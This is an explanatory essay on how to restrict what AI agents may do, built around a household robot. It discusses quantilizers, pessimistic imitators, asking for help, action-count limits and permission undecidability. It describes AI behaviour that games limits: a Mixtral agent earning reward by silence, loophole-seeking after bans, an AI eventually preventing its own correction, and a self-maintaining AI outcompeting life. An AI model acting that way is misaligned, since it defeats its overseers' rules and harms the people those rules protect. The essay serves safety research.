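
The bound depends on how often a person would take an action, but the robot has only a model's estimate of that rate, so 1/q multiplies the estimate. Suppose no careful person would ever tip water over a live power strip, but the model's training data included no such kitchen and it assigns the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then do it as often as 1 time in 10.

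Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this problem gets worse with more capable agents. They study a limit that developers use when they train language models by reward, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a model that imitates people:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/β(a)]

Here π is the agent's policy and β is the imitator's. The divergence is large if the agent often does things the imitator would be very unlikely to do, and infinite if the agent ever does something the imitator would never do. A quantilizer's divergence is also limited, to at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when q = 0.01.

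The proof concerns an idealized imitator that considers every hypothesis about a person that a computer program could express, and gives shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until something unprecedented happens, such as the arrival of the family's first blue kettle, and then does whatever earns the most reward. No recording made before the kettle arrives counts against this hypothesis. If it takes 20 more bits to write down than "behaves normally", it keeps about a millionth as much weight, however many of these recordings the imitator has seen.

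An agent can therefore switch to pure reward-seeking when the kettle arrives, for a one-time penalty of at most about 14 nats (20 × ln 2). Continuing to seek reward then adds almost no penalty, because the imitator now predicts that it will continue. More recordings help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events run out extremely slowly.

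One experiment tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an older language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded, and had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent could fit many of them into the available space. The first few silences used much of the budget, and later ones used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

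Ten nats corresponds roughly to behavior the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent stayed within its limit relative to the imitator, but probably not relative to people. When another model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

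The experiment confirmed that even a fairly tight limit can allow simple behaviour that hardly any person would show. It did not test the claim that the behaviour with the highest reward tends to be simple, and the failure it produced, a silent teacher, was mild.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three hypotheses remain about how a careful person would put out the candle:

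| | Snuff it | Blow it out | Pour water on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Lowest | 50% | 30% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator uses something like the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, so a quantilizer with q = 0.03 could pour water every time. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability instead, which rules out pouring. Its probabilities add up to only 80%, and the robot asks a person the other 20% of the time. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the lowest probability is never above the person's own, so staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

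The robot needs to ask less and less often, because the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over all time is finite. The decline can still be slow, with each halving of the rate taking nearly eight times as much experience. The larger obstacle is that Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the imitator. One could train several ordinary imitators and use the lowest probability any of them gives an action, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the imitators might miss the same possibility.

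*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to an agent that pursues reward directly. When the agent is uncertain enough that optimising seems risky, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that the agent's own optimising never causes any given simple event before a mentor has caused it. Once a mentor has scorched a tea towel in a kitchen, for example, the guarantee no longer covers scorching tea towels. A computable version of the agent is left to future work.

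### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that needs to judge only how similar two situations are, rather than weigh hypotheses about the whole world. At each of T steps, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own.

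Their main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in x, then

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant.

A perfectly safe mentor is not enough to prevent catastrophe if the agent asks for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues imagine dividing all situations into many small regions, where the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the others. The agent never learns the right action for most regions, and its small risks add up until catastrophe is almost certain. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn if mistakes were harmless.

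The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random so that it keeps learning. Before it takes an action, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor instead. Mistakes are rare because the agent learns from the mentor, and each one is small because the agent asks in unfamiliar situations.

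When n numbers describe a situation, regret provably shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the rate of asking to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both go to zero, so the agent eventually becomes about as safe as its mentor and almost never needs to ask. But this can take a very long time. To halve the guaranteed asking rate, T must grow 64-fold when n = 1 and about four trillion-fold when n = 10, and ten numbers can describe only a small part of a kitchen. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot might learn much faster.

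In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the four trillion to about four million, with a slightly weaker bound on safety. They also prove that such an agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the world after them.

Measuring similarity is difficult. A bottle of white spirit and a bottle of water look almost identical to a camera, but an agent should treat them very differently near a flame. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example, in which a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous just above 3 millimetres. They argue that a good description would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart, and that the agent only needs to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, not to know the whole description. Detecting unfamiliarity is easier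 than predicting every harm, but it still requires a description that separates the two bottles.

### Careless people and superhuman robots

All of these methods measure safety against a person, and people are often careless. Suppose 1 cook in 20 wanders off while the oil heats. Wandering off saves time, so a robot that ranks plans by speed will put plans that include it near the top. If the robot chooses only from the top 5% of plans (q = 0.05), it could wander off every time. Carelessness usually saves effort, so selecting for usefulness tends to amplify it.

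Designers could record only careful people, but confirming that a group has a low accident rate takes many recordings. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 recordings with no accident (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%). At ten minutes per table, that would take 5,000 hours, and the result would apply only to kitchens like the ones recorded.

When a robot is stronger or faster than people, whether a trusted person would do the same action depends on how the action is described. If the permitted action is "shut the drawer", which a person does with a push, a robot arm as heavy as a person's may do it at five times the speed, with 25 times the energy, and injure a child whose fingers are in the way. If the description includes speed and force, the robot has to stay within the human range, which wastes much of its ability. Even within that range, it may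 be less safe than a person. A person who brushes against a toddler feels the contact and gives way, but a rigid robot making the same movement may knock her over. Limiting a robot to what a person would do also excludes some harmless actions, such as taking a hot tray out of the oven with a bare metal gripper.

Some tasks are beyond any person. If a 250-kilogram bookcase falls on the grandfather, the robot may be able to lift it, but a quantilizer would never choose to, because the probability that a person would lift it is zero, and 1/q times zero is still zero. Trusted people could operate the robot by remote control, and the recordings would show what a person does with a robot's strength. Remote control doesn't help with tasks that are too fast for human reactions or too complicated for anyone to understand. A model could guess what a trusted person would do with such abilities, but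 only from very little evidence, which is where Cohen and colleagues expect imitators to be least reliable. They accept that their remedy may limit an AI to "decently-superhuman performance". Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### One person's act and a million copies

An act that is harmless when one person does it can be dangerous when a million machines do it at once. Suppose cheap electricity starts at 11 pm, and 1 household in 100 switches on its dishwasher in the first minute. Among a million households, that is 10,000 dishwashers drawing 2 kilowatts each, or 20 megawatts in total, which has little effect on a national grid. Robots that rank plans by cost will all put that minute near the top, and with q = 0.01 all of them may choose it. If they do, the million dishwashers will draw 2,000 megawatts,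 about as much as two large power stations produce.

Each robot has kept to its bound, because it has made an ordinary act only 100 times as likely. But the bound assumes that each action does a fixed amount of harm, and here the harm depends on what the other robots do. The fleet's behaviour is in effect one plan with a million separate choices, so a dangerous combination of actions can become (1/q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

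Copies of a robot also make the same mistakes. If a million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a small fire on a given day, there will be about 100 fires a day, and fire brigades can plan for that. A million identical robots with the same average rate could cause no fires for decades and then a million in one day, when a new brand of white spirit arrives in a bottle that they all mistake for water. The expected harm per robot is the same in both cases, and the quantilizer's bound limits only expected harm.

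One solution is to sample a single plan for the whole fleet from a model of what a million households do together. Such a model would give almost no probability to a million dishwashers starting in the same minute. But competing manufacturers would have to coordinate their robots, and few records show how a million households behave as a group under different conditions.

It would be easier to ask instead what a trusted person would do if she knew that a million others were about to do the same. She would probably start the dishwasher at a random time during the night, which solves the problem. But people rarely face that choice, so recordings of their behaviour don't show what they would do, and the robot would have to predict her judgement.

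## Loopholes at the edges of a fixed set

Every definition so far permits some harmful plans. How much this matters depends on how the robot chooses among permitted plans. A robot that chose at random would seldom pick a harmful one, but a robot that searches for the plan that best serves its goal may pick one every time, because harmful shortcuts are often fast. Such a plan is a loophole because it complies with the restriction as written but defeats its purpose.

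### The next plan down

Banning a bad plan often leads an agent to another much like it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, names this problem and argues that we should expect it. The argument has four steps:

- The agent searches for whatever best serves its goal.
- The forbidden plan scored highly in that search, which is why somebody had to forbid it.
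- Similar plans reach the goal in much the same way, so they score nearly as highly.
- The ban doesn't cover all of them.

Suppose the kitchen robot scores plans only by how fast they empty the table. Each time it picks a harmful plan, the family bans that plan. The scores here are invented and out of 100.

| Round | The robot's best remaining plan | Usefulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sweep everything onto the floor with one arm | 98 | 90 |
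| 2 | Tilt the table until everything slides off | 96 | 90 |
| 3 | Pull off the tablecloth with everything on it | 95 | 85 |
| 4 | Push everything into the rubbish bin | 91 | 70 |
| 5 | Tip everything into the toy box | 88 | 60 |
| 6 | Carry the dishes to the dishwasher in several trips | 70 | 1 |

Each of the first four bans lowers the robot's score by at most 4 points, so it keeps its basic method of moving everything at once, regardless of where it lands. It does the job properly only when the family has banned every faster plan, and a real kitchen allows far more than five. A ban on letting anything fall to the floor would have removed the first three plans. A ban on causing damage would have removed all five, but that rule is harm-based, so someone has to judge what counts as damage.

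The argument holds only in a complicated setting. In noughts and crosses, a program that must avoid the centre won't find an equivalent square that the ban misses, because there are only nine squares and anyone can check them. Chess is too complicated for people to check completely, but winning is defined exactly, so a chess program's designers don't have to keep banning bad moves. In a kitchen, nobody can list all the ways to clear a table or define a good result exactly.

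Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers notice that it plans to give people heroin, and they forbid this. It turns to other drugs, then to paying people to supply them, then to advertising. Each ban seems to work until the AI becomes more capable and finds a new option, and eventually it is capable enough to prevent anyone from changing it. Good behaviour after a ban is therefore weak evidence that the ban was broad enough. The kitchen robot might load the dishwasher for a year, then start throwing plates into the garden after an update lets it throw accurately.

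A milder version happened in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap down, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself so it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

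Arbital concludes that an AI should work within conservative categories of permitted strategies, rather than be allowed any strategy that isn't on a denylist. This is a good argument for allowlists, since a short list of permitted plans leaves room for far fewer harmful ones. But an entry on an allowlist can still cover harmful actions. "Put the dishes in the dishwasher" permits a fast robot to drop them in, and to include crystal glasses and a wooden salad bowl that the dishwasher could damage.

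In the comments on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it described anything people would build. He thought that a system that maximises an explicit goal, with patches for the bad cases, was "totally doomed" for many reasons, so sensible developers would choose another design. The article's author expected the alternatives to end up searching for a maximum somewhere too. Most of today's robot planners don't rank every plan by a single written score, which supports Christiano's doubt. But developers train many AI models by reward, and that training also searches for whatever scores well.

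### Drugs that nobody has banned yet

People also look for loopholes in bans, and drug law is an unusually well-documented example. The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls particular substances and chemical groups. According to the Home Office (2018), the UK's interior ministry, it covers more than 500 "new psychoactive substances", which are mainly synthetic drugs. The UK banned three successive generations of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, in 2009, 2013 and December 2016.

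New drugs keep appearing in Europe. Countries reported 48 for the first time in 2011, 101 in 2014 and 51 in 2017. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), counted another 50 in 2025 and now monitors 1,050. EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) says drug producers use a "reactive replacement strategy". After HHC, a modified form of a natural cannabis compound, came under international control, other modified forms became widely available. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* warns that China's controls on ten nitazenes, a group of very potent opioids, may similarly push the market towards new variants or a different family of opioids.

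In May 2016 the UK added a ban defined by effect, the Psychoactive Substances Act. It forbids making, supplying or importing any substance for human consumption that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It lists exemptions, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and leaves drugs that were already illegal to the older law. The Act works like an allowlist for psychoactive substances, because a new one is forbidden from the day somebody invents it. One of the government's aims was to end the game of "cat and mouse" with producers.

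The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the periods before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–59 in England and Wales who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Different new substances in samples sent to a Welsh testing project | 128 | 73 |
| Substances that Home Office testing found in the UK for the first time that year | 8 | 8 |

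Within six months, police had also identified 332 shops that no longer sold these drugs. The wider definition therefore seems to have reduced use. However, the Home Office had no comparison group, and the December 2016 ban under the older law may have caused part of the fall in variety. Sales moved partly to street dealers, and use in prisons stayed high.

The ban doesn't seem to have stopped people from inventing new drugs, though the numbers are small. The Home Office suggests that producers still gain by staying outside the 1971 Act, which has heavier penalties, and that they also design drugs to get round other countries' laws. A family that writes a good rule for its robot has the same problem if the manufacturer trains the robot to work fast in a million other homes.

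The legal disputes also changed. Instead of disputing a molecule's exact structure, some defendants argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was an exempt medicine, or that it wasn't psychoactive. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. In one case, it considered what the canisters' makers and sellers had intended them for, which is the kind of judgement a fixed list leaves out.

### Safe steps in a harmful order

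A plan can also cause harm when the list clearly permits every action in it. Suppose the robot may put the plug in the sink, turn on the tap and leave the kitchen. Any two of these are usually harmless, but all three together flood the floor.

A rule about order and timing can forbid this sequence once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many possible sequences to check them all. Twenty permitted skills make 8,000 sequences of three steps and about 10¹³ sequences of ten. Checking each skill separately covers 20 cases and none of the sequences. A simulator that tried a million sequences a second would need about four months for the ten-step ones. If the robot can also apply each skill to any of 50 objects, there are 1,000 choices at each step and 10³⁰ ten-step sequences, which would take the same simulator about two million times the age of the universe.

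Engineers can often check states instead of sequences of actions, because many sequences lead to the same state. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the kitchen, it has about a billion possible states, however long the sequences are. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues use this approach and can give guarantees over any number of steps. But it works only if the facts that matter are among the 30 and the robot can observe them.

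### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that regulators can't rely on observed states and should limit the number of actions an agent takes in a row. The paper is mainly about global catastrophes, but most of its reasoning also applies to robots in homes. Designers can leave obviously dangerous actions off the list, and a combination of two or three ordinary actions is usually not much riskier than one. But nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions optimised by a capable planner is safe.

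Impact measures and safe sets require someone to define and observe the state of the world. In an open environment, an agent sees only a small part of that state. Nobody knows exactly what would set off a global catastrophe, so nobody can say which features to monitor, and monitoring everything is impossible. Actions are easier to track because designers write the list of possible actions, and the agent can record each one it takes.

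In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions from any normal starting state has a very low risk. After T actions, the agent must either stop or continue only under a person's careful supervision. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as moving an object or sending a request to another program, and not the agent's internal reasoning. A developer would give the regulator the list of actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

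When several agents work together, the limit would apply to the whole network of their actions. Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. For example, one robot might plug the sink to soak a pan while another fills the kettle and leaves the tap running.

A limit on the length of action sequences is easy to check, and it would stop a robot from carrying out a long plan before anyone reviewed it. Evidence that the permitted sequences are safe is harder to get. With 20 skills, there are 20 times as many ten-step sequences as nine-step ones, so testers can try only a sample. A million trials without an accident are good evidence that an average sequence is safe, but a robot that searches for the fastest plan may choose a very unusual one. If one sequence in a trillion is both very fast and harmful, testers will almost certainly miss it, and the robot may choose it on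 its first day of use.

Household robots may also start in a state where a single action is dangerous. Lit burners are normal in kitchens, and putting a pan of oil on one takes one action, so even T = 1 could be too long. The count also depends on what the developer calls an action. Clearing 20 things from a table takes 40 actions if picking up and placing count separately, but one if "clear the table" is a single skill. With a limit of ten actions, the robot would have to stop three times during the job under the first count and never under the second. Osogami treats the choice of which actions to count as an open question, and a regulator would have to settle it for each kind of robot.

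### A question no algorithm can always answer

It can be impossible to tell what a set of permitted actions allows, even if everyone knows exactly what each action does. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this for computer permissions in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out basic operations that enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a user or an object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command enters it in a cell that didn't already contain it.

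In a home, the table's rows could be people and machines, and its columns appliances and locks. The family might want to know whether any sequence of permitted handovers could give a visitor's robot the right to open the medicine cabinet. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

The proof uses the table to simulate a computer. A chain of users, each owning the next, represents the computer's memory, and each user's rights over itself record what is in that part of the memory. Each step of the computation corresponds to a command, and when the program needs more memory, a command creates another user. Harrison and colleagues arrange the commands so that a certain right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will reach that state,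 so no algorithm can tell in every case whether the right will leak. They add that the question can be undecidable even for a single, fixed set of commands.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected two errors in other parts of the original paper, but the main theorem stands.

An algorithm can always answer the question in some restricted cases:

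- Every command carries out only one basic operation. No command can then create something and grant rights over it at the same time. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are not very realistic.
- No command creates users or objects. The number of possible tables is then finite, so a program can in principle search them all, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.
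- The system follows certain special designs. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a textbook on computer security, cites one that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular robot's permissions are safe. Harrison and colleagues likewise say that their result should not discourage people who verify individual operating systems. The theorem also suggests which actions to leave off an allowlist, because a robot that can't create new software agents or pass its permissions to other machines is much easier to check.

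This is easier but still not easy, because a house described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also assumes that each command has exactly its stated effect, which is true when a command changes an entry in a table but not when a robot pours water.

### Learning what the bans have in common

The robot could try to learn what the family's five bans obviously have in common. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner bans breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, the robot could infer a wider rule against breaking vases, or perhaps against breaking anything. On this view, a ban doesn't have to leave similar plans uncovered. Generalising in this way is more natural than it sounds, because even the first ban requires the robot to recognise white vases it has never seen, in any room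 and any light.

However, the robot might learn the wrong rule. The family can ban only what it notices, so all five bans also fit the rule "leave no damage that the family will notice". More examples of the same kind won't help the robot tell this rule from the intended one. The method works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits, which isn't guaranteed.

Arbital gives another reason for doubt. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules that are safe to eat has a very complicated shape, and people's examples are unlikely to cover all of it. This objection was stronger before AI models were trained on vast amounts of human writing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that current models learn concepts such as harmlessness and honesty early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations, though a model can understand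 a concept without being motivated by it.

The constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated partly support this reply, because a model turned particular accidents into general rules that mostly matched people's judgements. But the objection to slicing a banana suggests that a robot can generalise too broadly as well as too narrowly.

### Goals with a ceiling

Another reply is to limit how much the robot can gain from a harmful plan. In the table of six plans, suppose the family gives full marks for clearing the table within ten minutes and nothing extra for doing it faster. If the dishwasher plan meets that target, all six plans score the same, so the harmful plans similar to a banned one no longer score better than the good plan. The robot isn't yet safe, because it has no reason to prefer the dishwasher to the floor, but even a slight penalty for noise or breakage would now make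 the dishwasher plan score highest.

Supporters of this approach combine a ceiling with several constraints. For example, an AI might have the goal of making at most a million paperclips, within a year, for under $10,000, without causing anyone's death. Each constraint helps close loopholes in the others. The deadline prevents the AI from spending decades gathering power, and the ban on causing deaths prevents it from leaving a dangerous machine running after the deadline. They claim that each remaining loophole is harder to exploit than the last, so adding constraints eventually leaves only loopholes that are beyond the AI's ability.

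If each of three constraints misses 10% of harmful plans, independently of the others, only 1 harmful plan in 1,000 gets past all three. But the same people usually write all three, so the constraints are likely to miss the same plans. And even if the constraints are independent, 1,000 harmful plans get through when the search covers a million of them.

This reply is more convincing for an AI that might take over the world than for one that might break plates. Taking over the world involves many difficult steps, such as defeating armies, that have nothing to do with making paperclips, so designers can forbid those steps without hindering the work. In a kitchen, the harmful plans are often the easy ones, since sweeping dishes onto the floor takes less skill than loading them into a dishwasher.

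Even when a goal has a ceiling, the robot can still maximise its chance of reaching it. To maximise the chance that the table is clear at eight o'clock, it may finish early and then guard the table so that nobody puts down a cup. The family could instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-ranked plans instead of always choosing the best one, also weakens the search. All of these measures make the robot somewhat less useful, and a tight time limit would rule out most jobs that require long-term planning.

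### Restraint that applies to the action itself

Carlsmith questions whether an agent has to choose every action by its consequences. An AI could reject some actions because of what they are. Before speaking, it would check whether it was about to lie and, if so, stay silent, even if that would lead it to tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies, so the rule doesn't give it a goal to pursue by other means.

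Carlsmith compares this kind of restraint to a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say. A filter probably needs less accuracy than a goal. An AI can sort photographs of cats well even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours, but the differences would matter more if it searched for the most catlike image possible. Similarly, a robot whose concept of "rough handling" is slightly odd could still treat the family's dishes gently.

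But a robot with a filter still has to choose among the plans that pass, and if it chooses the fastest, it will again favour plans near the edge of what the filter allows. Carlsmith concedes this. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and such an AI may find a harmful way to do so that involves no lying in the exact sense it has learned. Its sense of the word may also shift as its picture of the world changes, just as a robot may come to see a floor as a set of loose tiles.

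The restraint can be too weak or too strong, like the weight on an impact penalty. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, since an AI might refuse useful work to avoid a tiny chance of breaking one.

The reply seems strongest if restraint affects which plans the AI looks for, as well as which it rejects. A careful cook, for example, doesn't think of ways to throw the plates and then check each against a rule. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI's restraint works like this in situations unlike its training.

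Carlsmith also wants to limit what the AI can do, because a ban is most likely to fail when the AI has many other ways to get the same result. If the kitchen robot's arm can lift only two kilograms, the robot can't tilt the table, however highly that plan scores, but it can still knock a glass onto the floor.

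## Whether effects that build up over time defeat every permitted set

A robot can obey every restriction, exploit no loophole and still cause harm gradually. For example, it could warp a wooden table by wiping it every evening with a cloth that is too wet.

People draw three conclusions from cases like this, and each needs its own evidence:

- Permitted effects can add up to harm.
- Nobody can foresee every effect.
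- Unforeseen effects must eventually destroy the conditions that people need to live.

Permitted effects add up and some effects are unforeseeable, but designers can do something about both. If unforeseen effects must also end in disaster, every permitted set fails in the long run, at least for an AI that can maintain itself without people.

### A thousand small emissions

Suppose 1,000 chemical plants share a valley, and the rules let each one emit 0.2% of the amount that would make the air harmful. If every plant emits as much as it is allowed, together they emit twice the harmful amount. Closing any one plant would lower the total only from 200% to 199.8%.

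Several of the definitions considered so far would permit every plant. If people fall ill once the total passes 100%, they would still have fallen ill without any one plant, so under the basic counterfactual definition none of the 1,000 plants has harmed anyone. An impact measure would give each plant only a small penalty. A trusted person running one plant might well have emitted the same amount.

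The usual remedy is to limit the total and divide it among the plants. A regulator could keep the total at half the harmful amount by allowing each plant 0.05%. A new plant could then open only if the others cut back.

The limit also has to allow for what is already in the air. Let S be the amount present, E the amount emitted each year and d the fraction that breaks down each year. Then

next year's S = (1 − d) · S + E,

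and S levels off at E/d. Suppose only 100 plants remain, each emitting 0.2% a year, so that E is 20% of the harmful amount. If half the substance breaks down each year, S levels off at 40%. If only a tenth does, S heads for 200% and passes the harmful level in the seventh year, although emissions never rise.

Permission to emit therefore has to depend on the running total, which becomes another state variable. A controller that keeps the world in a safe set can handle this if somebody measures the total and has authority over everyone who adds to it. These conditions are harder to meet with household robots, since robots from rival manufacturers could each record how much cooking fat they had poured down the sink without any of them having a record of how much was in the sewer.

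Somebody also has to know which total to measure. From about 1930, manufacturers filled fridges with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because these gases didn't catch fire or poison people. Chemists didn't work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light, so nobody listing the effects of a fridge in 1930 would have included ozone loss.

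### Foreseeing effects and correcting them

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, uses two examples from physics to explain when prediction works. We can predict the pressure of a gas in a box without following its molecules, because their movements average out. But when three bodies orbit one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million takes 20 days to become as large as the thing measured, and measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only ten days.

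A home contains both kinds of process. The robot can predict fairly well how warm the kitchen will be after an hour of cooking, but not which guest will knock over a glass in three weeks.

However, controlling something doesn't always require predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather, by measuring and correcting the temperature. Similarly, governments hadn't foreseen the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer, but they agreed in 1987 to limit production, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Unforeseen effects are therefore a serious problem for any definition that requires a complete forecast, but a less serious one where people can notice a change and reverse it in time.

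Some researchers doubt that correction can work for very capable AI. They distinguish between "control" as making a system do what its designers intended and "control" as steering all of its consequences. Aircraft engineers are very good at preventing crashes, but nobody steers how cheap flights affect cities, the climate or warfare. Those effects also influence what engineers build next.

Kitchen robots might load dishwashers perfectly for 20 years while fewer and fewer people learn to cook. Builders might then make kitchens too small for a person to work in, and manufacturers might design the next robots for those kitchens. Each robot would have done its job, and no rule about dishes would have covered these changes.

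### Machines that maintain themselves

The best-known argument that such consequences must end in disaster is "substrate needs convergence". It comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained it to other AI researchers. A system's substrate is its physical material, such as silicon for a computer and carbon compounds for a person. The argument concerns a superintelligent AI that can maintain itself, and treats it as a changing population of parts instead of a single agent. Petillo sets it out in nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

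1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Because of some of these effects, certain parts of the AI will promote growth more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
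6. Over time, the parts that best meet their own needs replace the others.
7. Silicon machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore expands until it destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is correct and aims only to show that it is plausible. Some of the argument's supporters think its conclusion can be proved.

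Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* explains how the selection would work. Parts wear out, so an AI that doesn't depend on people has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make new ones. Its hardware and code also vary, and some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies of themselves. These variants become more common even if no part of the AI has that as a goal.

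A small advantage is enough for a new type of part to spread. If 1 cooling pump in 1,000 is of a new type, and each production run increases the number of these pumps by 2% relative to the others, they will make up half of all pumps after about 350 runs, or 29 years at one run a month. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among self-sustaining machines would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in under 500 years. Part of the reasoning is that machines can copy code almost instantly and replace hardware within days or months, whereas people take decades to raise a new generation.

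This argument doesn't cover a kitchen robot whose parts come from factories that people run. But it does suggest leaving certain actions off any allowlist, above all building the machines that make the robot's own replacement parts.

### Keeping conditions within the range people need

The argument implies a physical definition of "human-compatible". Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, calls an AI safe if the conditions it changes around the Earth stay within the range that humans need to survive. In theory this has to hold for ever, and in practice for over a thousand years. If cᵢ(t) is the value of condition i at time t, such as the air temperature or the concentration of a poison, we can write the requirement as

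Lᵢ ≤ cᵢ(t) ≤ Uᵢ, for every condition i and every time t,

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lowest and highest values at which people can live.

This definition handles slow harm better than most of the others, because it applies to the air in the valley rather than to each plant's share of the emissions. Instruments can check many of its conditions, and nobody has to settle what people value.

The ranges need some refinement because conditions interact. People can bear dry air at 40 °C for much longer than very humid air at the same temperature, so separate limits on heat and humidity would be either too loose or too strict. The ranges also depend on who the people are and what equipment they have.

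The larger problem is that the definition permits far too much. Ellen describes it as a minimum threshold. A robot could break every plate and lock the grandfather in a warm, well-ventilated kitchen for the rest of his life while staying within the permitted range. The definition is useful as an outer limit, but a family would need many other rules within it.

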